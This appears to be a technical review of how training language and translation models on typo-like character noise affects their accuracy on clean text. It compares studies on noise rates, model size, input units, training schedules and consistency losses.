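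It makes sense to check first which kinds of noise hurt the normally trained model, because training can recover little where noise does no harm. Which kinds hurt depends on the data. Brom and Weigang found that removing punctuation barely affected their model on voice assistant requests, but lowered its score by 34 points when it classified Portuguese news articles as real or fake. The fake articles in that collection contain more quotation marks and exclamation marks, and the model relied on them.

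They then fine-tuned the model on articles without any punctuation or capitals. Accuracy on such articles rose from 60.6% to 93.1%, but accuracy on the original articles fell from 98.3% to 90.9%. The model did better on altered text than on clean text, as happened with the real misspellings in German. In both cases, the training data contained no clean examples of what the program altered. They didn't try leaving half of the articles intact, which might have avoided much of the loss.

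Informal writing also differs from edited prose in ways other than typos. On Reddit posts, training on the random edits of Karpukhin and colleagues changed BLEU by −0.5 from English to French and by +0.5 in the other direction. They suggest that slang, new words and deliberate abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique" are a bigger problem there than typos, and training on random edits doesn't prepare a model for such words.

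### How the cost grows with the rate

The most thorough test of the noise rate comes from Blaschke, Schütze and Plank (2023), in *Does Manipulating Tokenization Aid Cross-Lingual Transfer?*. They wanted models trained on a standard language to cope with its dialects, whose spelling varies, but they also tested each model on the standard language. The task was to label words with their part of speech. In each training sentence they chose between 0 and 95% of the words and deleted, replaced or inserted one character in each. They added no clean copy, and they averaged over five seeds. For XLM-R, a model pretrained on about a hundred languages, accuracy on the standard language was:

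| Words edited | 0% | 15% | 35% | 55% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| French | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 97 | 94 |
| Finnish | 98 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 96 | 94 |
| Dutch | 98 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 96 | 94 |
| Spanish | 99 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 97 | 93 |
| Norwegian (Bokmål) | 99 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 97 | 93 |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 98 | 97 | 97 | 96 | 95 | 92 |
| Arabic | 96 | 95 | 91 | 86 | 80 | 70 |

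In most of these languages, the loss in clean accuracy grows slowly until few correctly spelled words remain, then jumps. Raising the noise rate from 75% to 95% cuts the clean share from one word in four to one in twenty and lowers clean accuracy by 2 to 4 points in every language except German and Arabic. In German, the loss stays below one point at every noise rate, and the reason isn't obvious from the experiment.

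Arabic loses 5 points of accuracy at 35% noise and 26 points at 95%. Arabic writing leaves out most short vowels, so each letter matters more for identifying the word, and a random edit is probably more likely to produce another real word. The choice of model also matters. A model pretrained only on French fell from 89% to 66%. But at 15% noise, none of the 24 combinations of language and model lost more than about one point.

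Adding a clean copy seems to allow much higher rates. Srivastava and Chiang (2023), in *Fine-Tuning BERT with Character-Level Noise for Zero-Shot Transfer to Dialects*, always kept the full original training set and added either one noisy copy or four. With one noisy copy in which every word had an edit, clean accuracy changed as follows:

| Task | Clean training | Clean copy plus fully noised copy |
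|---|---|---|
| German requests, by intention | 98.2 | 98.4 |
| Italian requests, by intention | 97.5 | 97.9 |
| Romanian news, by topic | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| Spanish tweets, by sentiment | 66.9 | 66.3 |

All four changes are small compared with the variation between runs. The comparison with part-of-speech labelling is only suggestive, partly because the tasks differ. A sentence usually contains several clues, so classifying it as a whole is more forgiving than labelling every word. Of the two languages that appear in both studies, German lost almost nothing in either. Spanish lost 6 points at the highest rate without a clean copy and 0.6 with one, but these results come from different tasks and models.

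With four noisy copies of each sentence, the clean share falls to a fifth, and Romanian accuracy fell by up to 2.6 points. The largest drop came at the lowest noise rate. Accuracy was 75.1% with 25% of the words edited and 77.3% with all of them edited. Too much repetition is a better explanation than noise, which should lower accuracy more at higher rates. For this task alone, Srivastava and Chiang trained on the larger set for as many epochs as the smaller one, so the model went over each article ten times instead of four, and the five copies were most alike at 25% noise. A developer who saw only the 2.6-point drop might have lowered the noise rate and reduced accuracy further.

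More recent experiments have used lower rates. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) covers three language models: GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2, with 124 million, 500 million and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were sentiment classification, question answering and translation from English into French. A program put typos into about 10% of the words in 20, 30 or 40% of the training examples, so it edited only 2 to 4% of all training words. Each rate gives nine clean scores to compare with ordinary fine-tuning:

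| Examples with typos | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Largest fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 4 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |

The paper says typos mostly improved performance, but 15 of the 27 scores fell. Most changes are well under a point, the tests had 1,000 items, and each setting was apparently run only once, so chance could explain nearly all of the changes. The largest gain, from 35.5 to 44.0 for GPT-2 on question answering at the 40% rate, is almost certainly due to chance, since the same model's score fell at 20% and 30%. Still, the drift towards more and larger losses fits the other evidence.

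*Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French* (2025) trained models with noise that imitated scanning errors and damaged manuscripts, at rates of up to 100%. Models trained with little noise did best on clean text, but their scores fell quickly as the test text got noisier. Those trained with 50 or 100% noise lost only 6% of their score on average between the cleanest and the noisiest text, but they scored lower on clean text. For one of the two models, training with 10% noise gave better results on nearly clean text than any other rate, including zero.

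The best moderate rate varies from model to model. Blaschke, Körner and Plank (2025), in *Add Noise, Tasks, or Layers?*, edited 10, 20 or 30% of the words in Norwegian requests and tested three pretrained models. For recognising the user's intention, the best rate was 30% for one model and 20% for the other two, but the choice of rate changed scores by only about a point. For picking out details such as times and places, the best rate was 10% for two models and 30% for the third. Ten of the eleven versions of each test sentence were in dialect, so these results reflect performance on unfamiliar spellings more than on clean text.

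### A starting setting

A reasonable first run, given this evidence, would look like this:

- Leave half of the training examples untouched in each epoch, choosing a different half each time.
- In the other half, edit 20% of the words, so that about 10% of all training words contain a typo.
- Make one edit per chosen word, picking deletion, insertion, substitution or swap with equal probability.
- Draw new edits in every epoch.
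- Leave numbers and one-letter words alone, because an edit there can easily change the right answer.

None of the studies above tested exactly this combination. It is milder than the recipe of Karpukhin and colleagues, who edited four times as many words and lost at most 0.7 BLEU. It also resembles the recipe of Brom and Weigang, who added noise to half of the examples and found no loss on clean text. For Arabic, and perhaps other languages with short, dense words, adding noise to 10% of the words in the noised half is a safer start.

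If clean accuracy falls by more than the margin allows, the developer should first check whether the noise is responsible, since a different number of passes over the data can have the same effect. If it is, the developer can halve the share of edited words or keep the full clean training set and add the noisy examples to it. The second option takes more computation but gives up less protection. If clean accuracy holds and the model still handles typos badly, the developer can edit up to 40% of the words in the noised half. If errors remain at that level, they are worth examining, because the training noise may be of the wrong kind.

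Real misspellings, such as those in a log of users' corrections, are valuable if a developer has them. They should replace a listed word in perhaps one of every five occurrences, so that the correct spelling remains the most common form. Misspellings that are themselves real words should be used even less often or left out of the list. It helps to count the typos in the actual input first. If far fewer than 2% of the words are misspelled, the German and Czech results suggest that even a recipe that loses little accuracy on clean text may lose more there than it gains on misspelled text.

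## Model size, pretraining and input unit

There is little evidence that larger models lose less clean accuracy when trained on noisy text, and the most dramatic example is probably misleading. The idea is plausible because a larger model could have enough capacity to learn misspellings as well as correct spellings, while a small one might have to give up some clean accuracy to learn both.

### A weak model that collapsed

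Belinkov and Bisk trained a very simple translation model called meanChar alongside their charCNN. It represents each word by the average of its letters' vectors, so "form", "from" and any other ordering of those letters get the same vector. The model therefore gets the same score on clean text as on text with the letters of each word fully shuffled.

meanChar's simplicity lowers its accuracy even without noise. With normal training, it scored about 8 BLEU below charCNN on clean French, 7 below on German and 22 below on Czech. Noise training seemed to do far more damage. With the mixture of shuffled words, keyboard typos and real misspellings, meanChar lost 31 BLEU on French, falling from 34.26 to 3.10, while charCNN lost 5.6 on the same data.

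One could conclude that meanChar had too little capacity to learn three kinds of noise at once. Its other clean scores make that hard to believe:

| Training text | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.26 | 27.53 | 3.73 |
| Keyboard typos | 31.88 | 10.04 | 2.03 |
| Real misspellings | 26.94 | 15.65 | 1.66 |
| Shuffled words and keyboard typos | 13.60 | 26.59 | 9.97 |
| Shuffled words and real misspellings | 28.28 | 13.87 | 4.89 |
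| Keyboard typos and real misspellings | 31.30 | 6.62 | 1.62 |
| All three | 3.10 | 8.02 | 1.73 |

The meanChar model represents a shuffled word the same way as the original, so shuffled sentences are equivalent to clean ones. Training on the mixture of all three noises, which was therefore effectively one-third clean text, gave a French score of 3.10. Training on keyboard typos and real misspellings, with no clean sentences, gave 31.30. A lack of capacity can't explain why the easier training text led to a score about a tenth as high.

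The results also conflict across languages. Adding shuffled words to keyboard typos lowered the French score by 18 BLEU and raised the German score by 17. In Czech, that mixture gave a much better clean score than clean training, which suggests that the clean run went badly.

The collapsed French model also scored only 3.28 on keyboard typos and 2.76 on real misspellings, although it had been trained on both. If it had traded clean accuracy for robustness, it would have done well on at least one of them. It had barely learned to translate, most likely because the optimisation failed.

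Some models are prone to failed training runs. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* fine-tuned PIXEL, which reads text as images, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using ten seeds for each learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00004, nine of the ten runs succeeded and the average accuracy was 61.4%. At 0.00005, none succeeded and the average was 36.4%, close to chance for three possible answers. BERT trained successfully at both rates. Testing only the higher rate could have made PIXEL look too weak for the task.

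Repeating the meanChar runs with several seeds and learning rates would probably show whether the model was too small or optimisation failed. A model that is too small should reach a similarly high training loss every time, whereas failed optimisation tends to give losses that vary widely between runs. Until someone does this, the fall to 3.10 is poor evidence that weak models lose more clean accuracy from noise training.

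### Three models of different sizes

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* allows a comparison over a much wider range of sizes, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Llama-2 (7 billion). The table gives accuracy for sentiment, F1 for question answering and BLEU for translation, all on clean text:

| Task | Model | No typos | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 | 91.33 | 91.72 | 91.32 | 90.91 |
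| | Qwen2 | 94.41 | 94.21 | 94.02 | 94.21 |
| | Llama-2 | 94.12 | 94.00 | 94.42 | 94.11 |
| Question answering | GPT-2 | 35.51 | 35.28 | 34.93 | 43.97 |
| | Qwen2 | 68.00 | 70.01 | 69.63 | 69.62 |
| | Llama-2 | 85.72 | 86.91 | 86.12 | 83.71 |
| Translation | GPT-2 | 5.08 | 4.99 | 4.91 | 4.79 |
| | Qwen2 | 44.80 | 45.25 | 45.38 | 44.48 |
| | Llama-2 | 51.95 | 53.11 | 51.72 | 52.04 |

The percentages are shares of training examples, so even in the 40% column only about 4% of the training words have typos. The noised examples were probably selected by influence (how strongly an example affects the trained model) rather than at random. A side experiment compares the two methods, and the main results match its figures for selection by influence.

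GPT-2's score fell in seven of its nine comparisons, while each of the two larger models' scores fell in four of nine. This fits the capacity explanation, but the differences are tiny. No sentiment score moved by more than 0.42 points, while three Llama-2 models trained on clean reviews with different seeds ranged from 94.0 to 94.5%. GPT-2's translation score fell steadily, but a model that scores 5 BLEU can barely translate. The largest fall in the table, 2.0 points, was for Llama-2, the largest model.

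GPT-2's jump to 43.97 on question answering may be a misprint rather than a lucky run. Swapping the first two digits gives 34.97, which is close to the neighbouring scores of 35.28 and 34.93.

Size is also not the only difference between the three models. GPT-2 had all its weights trained, while Qwen2 and Llama-2 used QLoRA, a low-rank method that stores the pretrained weights in compressed form, leaves them fixed and trains a small correction to each weight matrix *W*:

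$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* is a *d* × *r* matrix and *A* is *r* × *k*. Here α is a scaling constant. For question answering, Llama-2 was trained with *r* = 16. At that rank, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million, less than 1% as many. Training so few parameters may also do less damage to clean accuracy, so a small loss in Llama-2 could be due to the model's size or to this training method.

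The researchers checked this by also training GPT-2 with low-rank updates, but only on sentiment. Typos had a negligible effect there, and with 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy was similar for full fine-tuning (75.5%) and low-rank updates (73.9%). This gives some reassurance for sentiment, but the check doesn't cover question answering or translation, where the scores moved more. Training length also varied. For translation, GPT-2 trained for 30 epochs, Llama-2 for 10 and Qwen2 for 3.

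### Looking for the effect of size alone

A proper test would train several sizes of one model with and without typos, using the same method throughout and repeating every run with several seeds. No such experiment seems to exist.

Tao and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of model size by training two sizes of Qwen2.5. The larger model lost more clean accuracy on news topics and the smaller one lost more on film reviews, so the results provide little evidence about that effect.

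In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. They trained each model on 122,806 instructions with responses, and altered none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the instructions. This design also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the small models used ordinary low-rank updates and the large ones used QLoRA. Misspelling was only one of six alterations, which also included deleting and shuffling words. A misspelled instruction had typos in 25% of its words, so even when every instruction was altered, only about 4% of the instruction words had a typo.

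With so little character noise, a large drop in clean accuracy would be surprising. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the two smaller models' clean scores stayed within 0.2 points of their scores without noise. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 63.0 without noise, then 66.0, 62.7, 62.9 and 66.2 as the share of altered instructions rose. These scores moved up and down by about 3 points with no trend, so the changes probably come from something other than the noise.

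### Pretraining, or plenty of data

The evidence on pretrained models is more encouraging. Srivastava and Chiang (2023), in *BERTwich*, fine-tuned BERT on 67,300 examples of film-review text. Each model received one clean copy of the data and a second copy in which every letter had a fixed chance of an edit. The baseline simply received the clean text twice, so extra training steps can't explain any difference. The test set had 872 reviews, and the noisy version put a keyboard typo in every word:

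| Letters edited in the second copy | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean reviews | 91.0 | 91.0 | 91.3 | 91.6 | 91.2 |
| Accuracy with a typo in every word | 51.5 | 62.6 | 65.1 | 66.1 | 65.6 |

At a 40% rate, fewer than 5% of six-letter words in the second copy stay intact. Even so, accuracy on clean reviews didn't fall, and accuracy on misspelled reviews rose by 14 points. The scores are averages over five runs, with 95% intervals of ±0.4 to ±1.0 points, so a half-point drop in clean accuracy could go undetected. German BERT gave a similar result on short requests. On clean text, the baseline scored 97.5% and the versions trained with noise scored 97.8 to 98.3%.

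BERTwich also includes a small test of capacity. Srivastava and Chiang added one or two untrained layers to BERT's twelve and repeated the fine-tuning. Clean accuracy mostly stayed between 90 and 91.5% at every noise rate, so the extra layers had no visible effect on the clean accuracy lost to noise training. One 14-layer version averaged only 89.2% at the highest rate, 1.3 points below its own baseline, but with an interval of ±6.1 points. One failed run at about 81% and four normal ones would produce roughly this average and interval, so the drop is not clear evidence that noise training lowers clean accuracy.

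A test with low-rank updates helps with the confounding in the three-model comparison. With these updates, noise training raised BERT's accuracy on misspelled reviews from 51.6% to 64.6%, almost the same gain as with full fine-tuning. Restricting the weight updates therefore doesn't seem to stop a model from learning to handle typos, but this result doesn't show whether the restriction protects clean accuracy.

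Pretraining may reduce the loss of clean accuracy because much of the model's ability on clean text is in place before fine-tuning starts, so less of that ability depends on the noisy data. In the SST-2 experiments of *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, BERT reached 78.8% when trained from random weights and 92.3% when trained from the pretrained ones. Training only a classifier on top of the unchanged pretrained network gave 86.1%. The charCNN of Belinkov and Bisk, by contrast, had to learn French from misspelled sentences alone.

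Pretrained models can still lose accuracy. XLM-R lost 4 to 6 points in most of the European languages that Blaschke and colleagues tested when 95% of the training words were misspelled. Continuing BERT's pretraining on noisy Wikipedia text lowered its clean accuracy on film reviews by about 2 points. None of these experiments trained the same architecture on the same noisy data both with and without pretraining, so the benefit of pretraining remains an inference.

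A large amount of task data may serve the same purpose. In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) trained a Czech-to-English translation system from scratch on a very large collection of translated sentences. Their noise imitated errors found in corpora of learners' and native speakers' writing, including character edits, wrong capitals, missing accents, and errors in punctuation and word order. The noise-trained system was trained on a mixture of original and noised sentences for the same number of steps as the baseline.

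They tested both systems on 2,223 sentences that people had typed into a translation website, and on the same sentences after manual correction. Noise training lowered BLEU on the corrected sentences from 50.9 to 50.5 and raised it on the originals from 43.3 to 47.0. That recovers about half of what the errors had cost. On these figures, noise training pays off once roughly one sentence in ten is as messy as the ones in the test. (The corrected sentences are not quite clean text in the sense used here, because someone edited them, but they are a fair substitute.)

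In the same study, correcting the text first with a separate model worked better than noise training for labelling words with their grammatical features and for finding names, two tasks with much less training data. Náplava and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a model can't learn both the task and the errors from few examples. They conclude that noise training suits large models with a lot of data. But their experiments change the model, the amount of data and the task together, so the results can't show which of these matters. The task alone might explain the difference, since a translation can still be good if one word is misread, while a system that labels every word is marked down for each mistake.

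### Letters, word pieces or pictures

Character-level models may lose less clean accuracy than subword models when trained on noisy text. In an example from BERTwich, a subword model that learns to treat "studebt" as "student" must change how it processes the piece "stud", which is also a correct English word. A character-level model may need to change less, because "studebt" and "student" share most of their letters.

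In the comparison by Heigold and colleagues, the score on clean text fell by 1.2 BLEU with subword input and 0.1 with character input, but they tested only one language pair. Character input does not guarantee a small loss, because charCNN builds its word vectors from letters and still lost up to 14 BLEU.

Other comparisons of input units mostly measure how well models handle noisy text, not how much training on noise lowers clean accuracy. *ByT5* (2021) introduced a model that reads bytes and compared it with mT5, a similar model with subword input. When both the fine-tuning and test data were noisy, the byte model's scores fell less than mT5's in every noise condition. *CharacterBERT* (2020) compared BERT with a version that builds its word vectors from characters, on a medical inference task. When 40% of the test words were misspelled, the gap between the models grew from less than 1 F1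 to about 5. Training on misspellings made both models more robust, and the character version kept its lead.

Switching the input unit can reduce clean accuracy far more than noise training does. PIXEL tolerates typos very well without training on them. With typos in the test text at a 40% rate, it lost 3.5% of its clean accuracy on film reviews and 7.2% on the inference task, compared with 20.4% and 23.7% for BERT. But its clean accuracy in *Beyond Clean Accuracy* was much lower than BERT's, at 85.9% against 92.3% on film reviews and 65.7% against 76.8% on English inference. A developer who mostly expects clean text would do better to keep BERT and add a noisy copy of the training data, which caused no measurable loss of clean accuracy in BERTwich.

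### How much is left to gain?

Most early experiments used models whose accuracy fell sharply on text with typos. Many large models now handle typos fairly well without special training, so for them the training may not be worth even a small loss of clean accuracy.

Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, put typos into 10 to 100% of the words in a translation test and scored the output with COMET, a learned measure of translation quality on which the clean scores here are just under 90. For each model they fitted a straight line to the loss, whose slope gives the number of points the model would lose if every word had a typo. These are the results from English to French when the typo is a swap of two neighbouring letters:

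| Model | Parameters | Clean score | Loss with a swap in every word | Loss with a swap in 2% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 233 million | 87.7 | 71.0 | 1.4 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 88.1 | 21.8 | 0.4 |
| Tower | 7 billion | 88.8 | 18.7 | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | Not public | 88.8 | 4.5 | 0.1 |

The last column applies the fitted line to a more realistic typo rate. Peters and Martins cite an estimate that 2.2% of the English words in a collection of Reddit posts are misspelled.

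The four models are within about a point of each other on clean text, but their losses from typos differ by a factor of sixteen. None of the three open models uses a technique designed for robustness. The tokenizer doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-3.5 also receives badly fragmented words. Keyboard typos raise the average number of tokens per English word from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 has apparently learned to handle these fragments, perhaps because its training text contained many typos.

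Size seems to be only part of the reason. The 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB tolerated swaps about as well as the 3.3-billion version, while M2M, a multilingual translation model with 1.2 billion parameters, did nearly as badly as OPUS.

Within one model family, larger models tolerated typos better. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, gave Gemma 2 models dictionary definitions and asked for the word, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". They kept only the definitions that a model answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word. The 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter models still answered 86, 93 and 95% correctly, respectively. Each model had its own set of definitions, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1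 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), 20% character typos changed 16.0% of the decisions of a 0.8-billion-parameter model and 8.0% of those of its 4-billion-parameter version.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models with realistic typos in twelve languages. With typos at 10% of the word count, Gemma models of 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters lost 9.9, 5.7 and 3.7% of their average scores. These scores were about 21, 49 and 59, so each model lost between 2 and 3 points. The larger models look more robust when losses are given as percentages, mainly because they started from higher scores.

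These losses put a ceiling on what noise training can achieve. Suppose a share *t* of the words have typos, the model would lose *S* points if all of them did, and noise training recovers a share *r* of the loss at a clean-text cost of *c* points. Then, roughly:

$$\text{net gain} \approx r\,S\,t - c$$

In experiments by Brom and Weigang and by Náplava and colleagues, noise training recovered about half of the loss. At that rate (*r* = 0.5), and with typos in 2% of words, noise training is worthwhile for OPUS if it lowers the clean-text score by less than 0.7 COMET points. The limit is about 0.2 points for NLLB and Tower and 0.04 for GPT-3.5, a difference too small for most experiments to detect. It would be lower still for newer models that handle typos even better.

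Large models still fail on harder tasks and heavier noise. Zhao and colleagues found that typos hurt mathematical reasoning much more than they hurt judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025), Qwen3-30B, with its step-by-step thinking mode off, solved 94% of a set of school maths problems without added typos, but only 48% at typo strength 30 on a scale that ran to 100. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports clear losses in every language model tested as the typo rate rose. Applications with very messy input, or where a single misread word ruins the answer, may therefore still gain a lot from character-noise training.

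The first step with a large model is to measure how much accuracy it loses on typos like those its users make. If the loss is smaller than the non-inferiority margin, noise training could reduce clean accuracy by more than it can recover on typos. If the loss is larger, an alternative to noise training is to put a spelling corrector in front of the model, which doesn't change the model's weights. Peters and Martins tested a corrector based on a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, and on clean text it never lowered the translation score by more than 0.11 points. With typos in at least half of the words, it raised the OPUS score by more than 40 points. However, it slightly lowered GPT-3.5's score on noisy input, and on real Reddit posts it lowered the scores of all four models by at least a point, probably because it changed informal words that were not mistakes.

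## Training order and losses that protect clean accuracy

After choosing a model and a type of noise, a developer still has to decide when in training to add the noise and what the loss should train the model to do with it. Either choice could change clean accuracy even if the total amount of noise stays the same. There is little good evidence on training order and somewhat more on losses.

### Four schedules

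The simplest schedule trains the model on clean text until the validation score stops rising, then trains it for a shorter time on noisy text. The model first learns the task from correct spellings, so noise can reduce clean accuracy only in the second phase. The risk is that the model forgets some of what it learned, and clean accuracy falls from its peak at the end of the first phase while accuracy on noisy text keeps rising.

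Mixed training shuffles clean and noisy examples together throughout training. Most work on robustness does this, according to Náplava and colleagues. Because the model always sees some clean text, it is unlikely to forget what it has learned from that text. If mixed training fails, clean accuracy rises throughout but levels off below the baseline's.

A third option is to start with no noise and raise the share of noisy words in stages, for example to 5%, 10% and then 20%. The model learns the task on nearly clean text and has time to adjust to each increase. If clean accuracy drops after an increase and doesn't recover before the next one, the share is rising too fast or is already too high.

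The last option adds a final phase on clean text only, after any of the other schedules. This should restore clean accuracy, but the model may lose the robustness it gained because the final phase doesn't train it on typos. Accuracy on noisy text would then fall while clean accuracy rises or stays flat.

The developer needs both clean and noisy validation scores to spot these failures. *Improving Neural Machine Translation Robustness via Data Augmentation* (2019) stopped noisy fine-tuning once perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts the reference translation) had not improved on noisy validation text for three epochs. A developer using that rule alone can't tell whether the model is getting worse on clean text.

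### Noisy fine-tuning without a control

In *Revisiting Robust Neural Machine Translation*, Passban, Saladi and Liu (2020) trained transformers on 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs, then fine-tuned them for 50,000 steps on partly misspelled text. Half the sentences contained one real misspelling each, so about 2% of all words were misspelled. Heigold and colleagues had used the same training order with more noise.

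Clean BLEU rose by 0.3 to 1.2 points in all six comparisons, which covered two translation directions with words, subwords or characters as input. On test text with 10% of the words misspelled, BLEU rose by 4 to 8 points. The misspellings came from the same lists that did so much damage in Belinkov and Bisk's experiments, but here nearly all the correct spellings stayed in the training text.

Passban and colleagues report no model fine-tuned on clean text for the same 50,000 steps, so the gains on clean text don't show that noise helps there. They also started the learning rate at 0.001 and halved it every 5,000 steps, so it ended about 500 times lower. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training often improves a model by itself. The training and test misspellings came from the same lists, so the models could have memorised many of them.

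### Does the order matter?

The closest thing to a comparison of schedules is by Miao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation with Iterative Scheduled Data-Switch Training*. Their noise apparently deletes, replaces or swaps whole words, up to 10% of each sentence, so the results may not carry over to typos. Besides noisy fine-tuning and mixed training, they tested a method that alternates between stages focused on noisy text and stages focused on clean text. These are the BLEU scores on clean text, with two test sets for French:

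| Training | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | French to English, 2014 | French to English, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 34.82 | 27.78 | 26.83 | 31.76 | 31.14 |
| Clean, then noisy | 34.90 | 27.75 | 25.76 | 32.37 | 30.71 |
| Mixed | 34.85 | 27.72 | 24.07 | 31.87 | 30.71 |
| Mixed, with a matching penalty | 36.59 | 28.21 | 26.51 | 32.83 | 31.37 |
| Alternating, with a matching penalty and rising noise | 37.28 | 28.93 | 27.45 | 34.11 | 32.67 |

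Noisy fine-tuning and mixed training differ by at most half a point except in Chinese, where mixed training did 1.7 points worse. The alternating method has the best clean score everywhere, but it was also allowed many training steps. Each clean stage ran for up to 150,000 steps and each noisy stage for up to 200,000, so five stages starting with noisy text could total 900,000. Miao and colleagues don't give step counts for the other systems, but they found that validation scores improved as they added stages, so longer training could account for some of the advantage.

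They also tested the rising noise rate separately, on French. In the full method, a program draws each batch's noise rate at random between zero and a ceiling, and the ceiling after *t* of a stage's *T* steps is

$$R(t) = R_{\max}\sqrt{t/T}$$

with *R*max at 10%. The average rates in this table follow from the formula, on the assumption that every variant used the same 10% maximum:

| Noise rate | Average | Clean, 2014 | Clean, 2015 | Social media, 2018 | Social media, 2019 |
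|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, below a rising ceiling | About 3% | 34.11 | 32.67 | 28.16 | 30.77 |
| Random, below a fixed ceiling | 5% | 33.77 | 31.21 | 26.25 | 29.44 |
| Rising, without the random draw | 6 to 7% | 33.47 | 31.37 | 26.22 | 30.43 |
| Fixed | 10% | 32.15 | 29.93 | 23.70 | 27.51 |

Miao and colleagues conclude that scheduling the noise is important. But the variants with better clean scores also had less noise on average, with one small exception, so the schedule may have helped mainly by reducing the total noise. A constant rate of 3% would have been a better control.

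Two other experiments with noise curricula are less informative about clean text. In *Neural Spelling* (2025), a language model learned to correct text spelled out from brain signals, with letter noise that increased in stages. The larger of two models scored 44.4 BLEU with the curriculum and 35.8 without it, but these scores are for noisy input only. In *A Curriculum Learning Method for Improved Noise Robustness in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2016), a curriculum reduced speech recognition errors in loud noise but increased them on clean speech, where the word error rate was 15.9%, compared with 13.6% for the same method without the curriculum.

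Misspellings can be added during pretraining or fine-tuning, and *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (2021) compared the two for a BERT model that interprets requests about flights. Continuing BERT's pretraining for 9,500 steps on text with 5% misspellings raised F1 for picking out details in misspelled requests only from 86.5 to 86.8, whereas adding misspellings in fine-tuning raised it to 94.6. Clean scores stayed within 0.3 points of the baseline with either method and with both combined.

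None of these experiments compares schedules for character noise with equal training and equal noise, so they don't support a ranking. A fair test is not hard to design. With 100,000 training steps and noise in 25% of all the examples the model sees, the schedules could be:

| Schedule | Share of examples with noise |
|---|---|
| Clean, then noisy | 0% for 50,000 steps, then 50% for 50,000 |
| Mixed | 25% throughout |
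| Rising | From 0% to 50% in a straight line |
| Clean last phase | 33% for 75,000 steps, then 0% for 25,000 |

All four runs, and a fifth on clean text only, should use the same learning rate at each step. Otherwise a schedule could score higher only because its clean phase fell where the learning rate was low. Until someone runs such a test, mixed training is a sensible default because it needs no decision about when to switch.

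### Matching the predictions on clean and noisy copies

A different way to protect clean accuracy is to change the loss. Namysl and colleagues, whose name-finding systems learned from the correct labels on both clean and noisy copies, also tested a stability loss. It uses the label only for the clean copy *x* and asks the model to make the same prediction for the noisy copy x̃:

$$L(x,y;\theta) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

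The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

The stability loss did slightly worse than training on labels for both copies. Averaged over the eight pairings of model and dataset, it lowered clean F1 by 0.15 points, while labels on both copies raised it by 0.20. On text with scanning errors, the gains were 9.5 points with the stability loss and 10.3 with labels on both copies. A follow-up, *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling* (2021), also found that labels on both copies generally worked better.

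There are two plausible reasons. First, if the model gets the clean sentence wrong, the stability loss teaches it to make the same mistake on the noisy one. Second, the model can reduce the divergence by changing either prediction. If it assigns the right answer a probability of 90% on the clean copy and 60% on the noisy copy, it can raise the second or lower the first. The first term of the loss penalizes lowering the clean probability, but a large α makes that penalty relatively smaller, and clean F1 did fall when Namysl and colleagues set α to 5.

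A matching penalty may work better when it supplements the labels on noisy text than when it replaces them. Miao and colleagues found that adding one to mixed training raised clean BLEU on all five test sets, by 0.5 to 2.4 points. However, the penalty might improve clean accuracy even without noise. Training usually switches off random parts of the network at each step (dropout), so two passes over the same clean sentence give slightly different predictions. Training with a penalty on that difference would be a useful control. *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* found no such benefit on requests to voice assistants, where adding a penalty to training with several kinds of noise changed clean scores by between −0.5 and +0.1 points.

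Freezing the side of the comparison that processes clean text prevents training from lowering the loss by making the clean prediction worse. Passban and colleagues did this with a second copy of the encoder, the part of a translation model that reads the source sentence. The copy had been trained on clean text, its weights stayed fixed, and it always received the correctly spelled sentence. The loss penalised the distance between its summary of the sentence and that of the encoder being trained. For English to German with subwords, this method scored 29.49 BLEU on clean text, compared with 28.80 for ordinary noisy fine-tuning. In the other five comparisons, the two methods' clean scores differed by less than 0.2 points.

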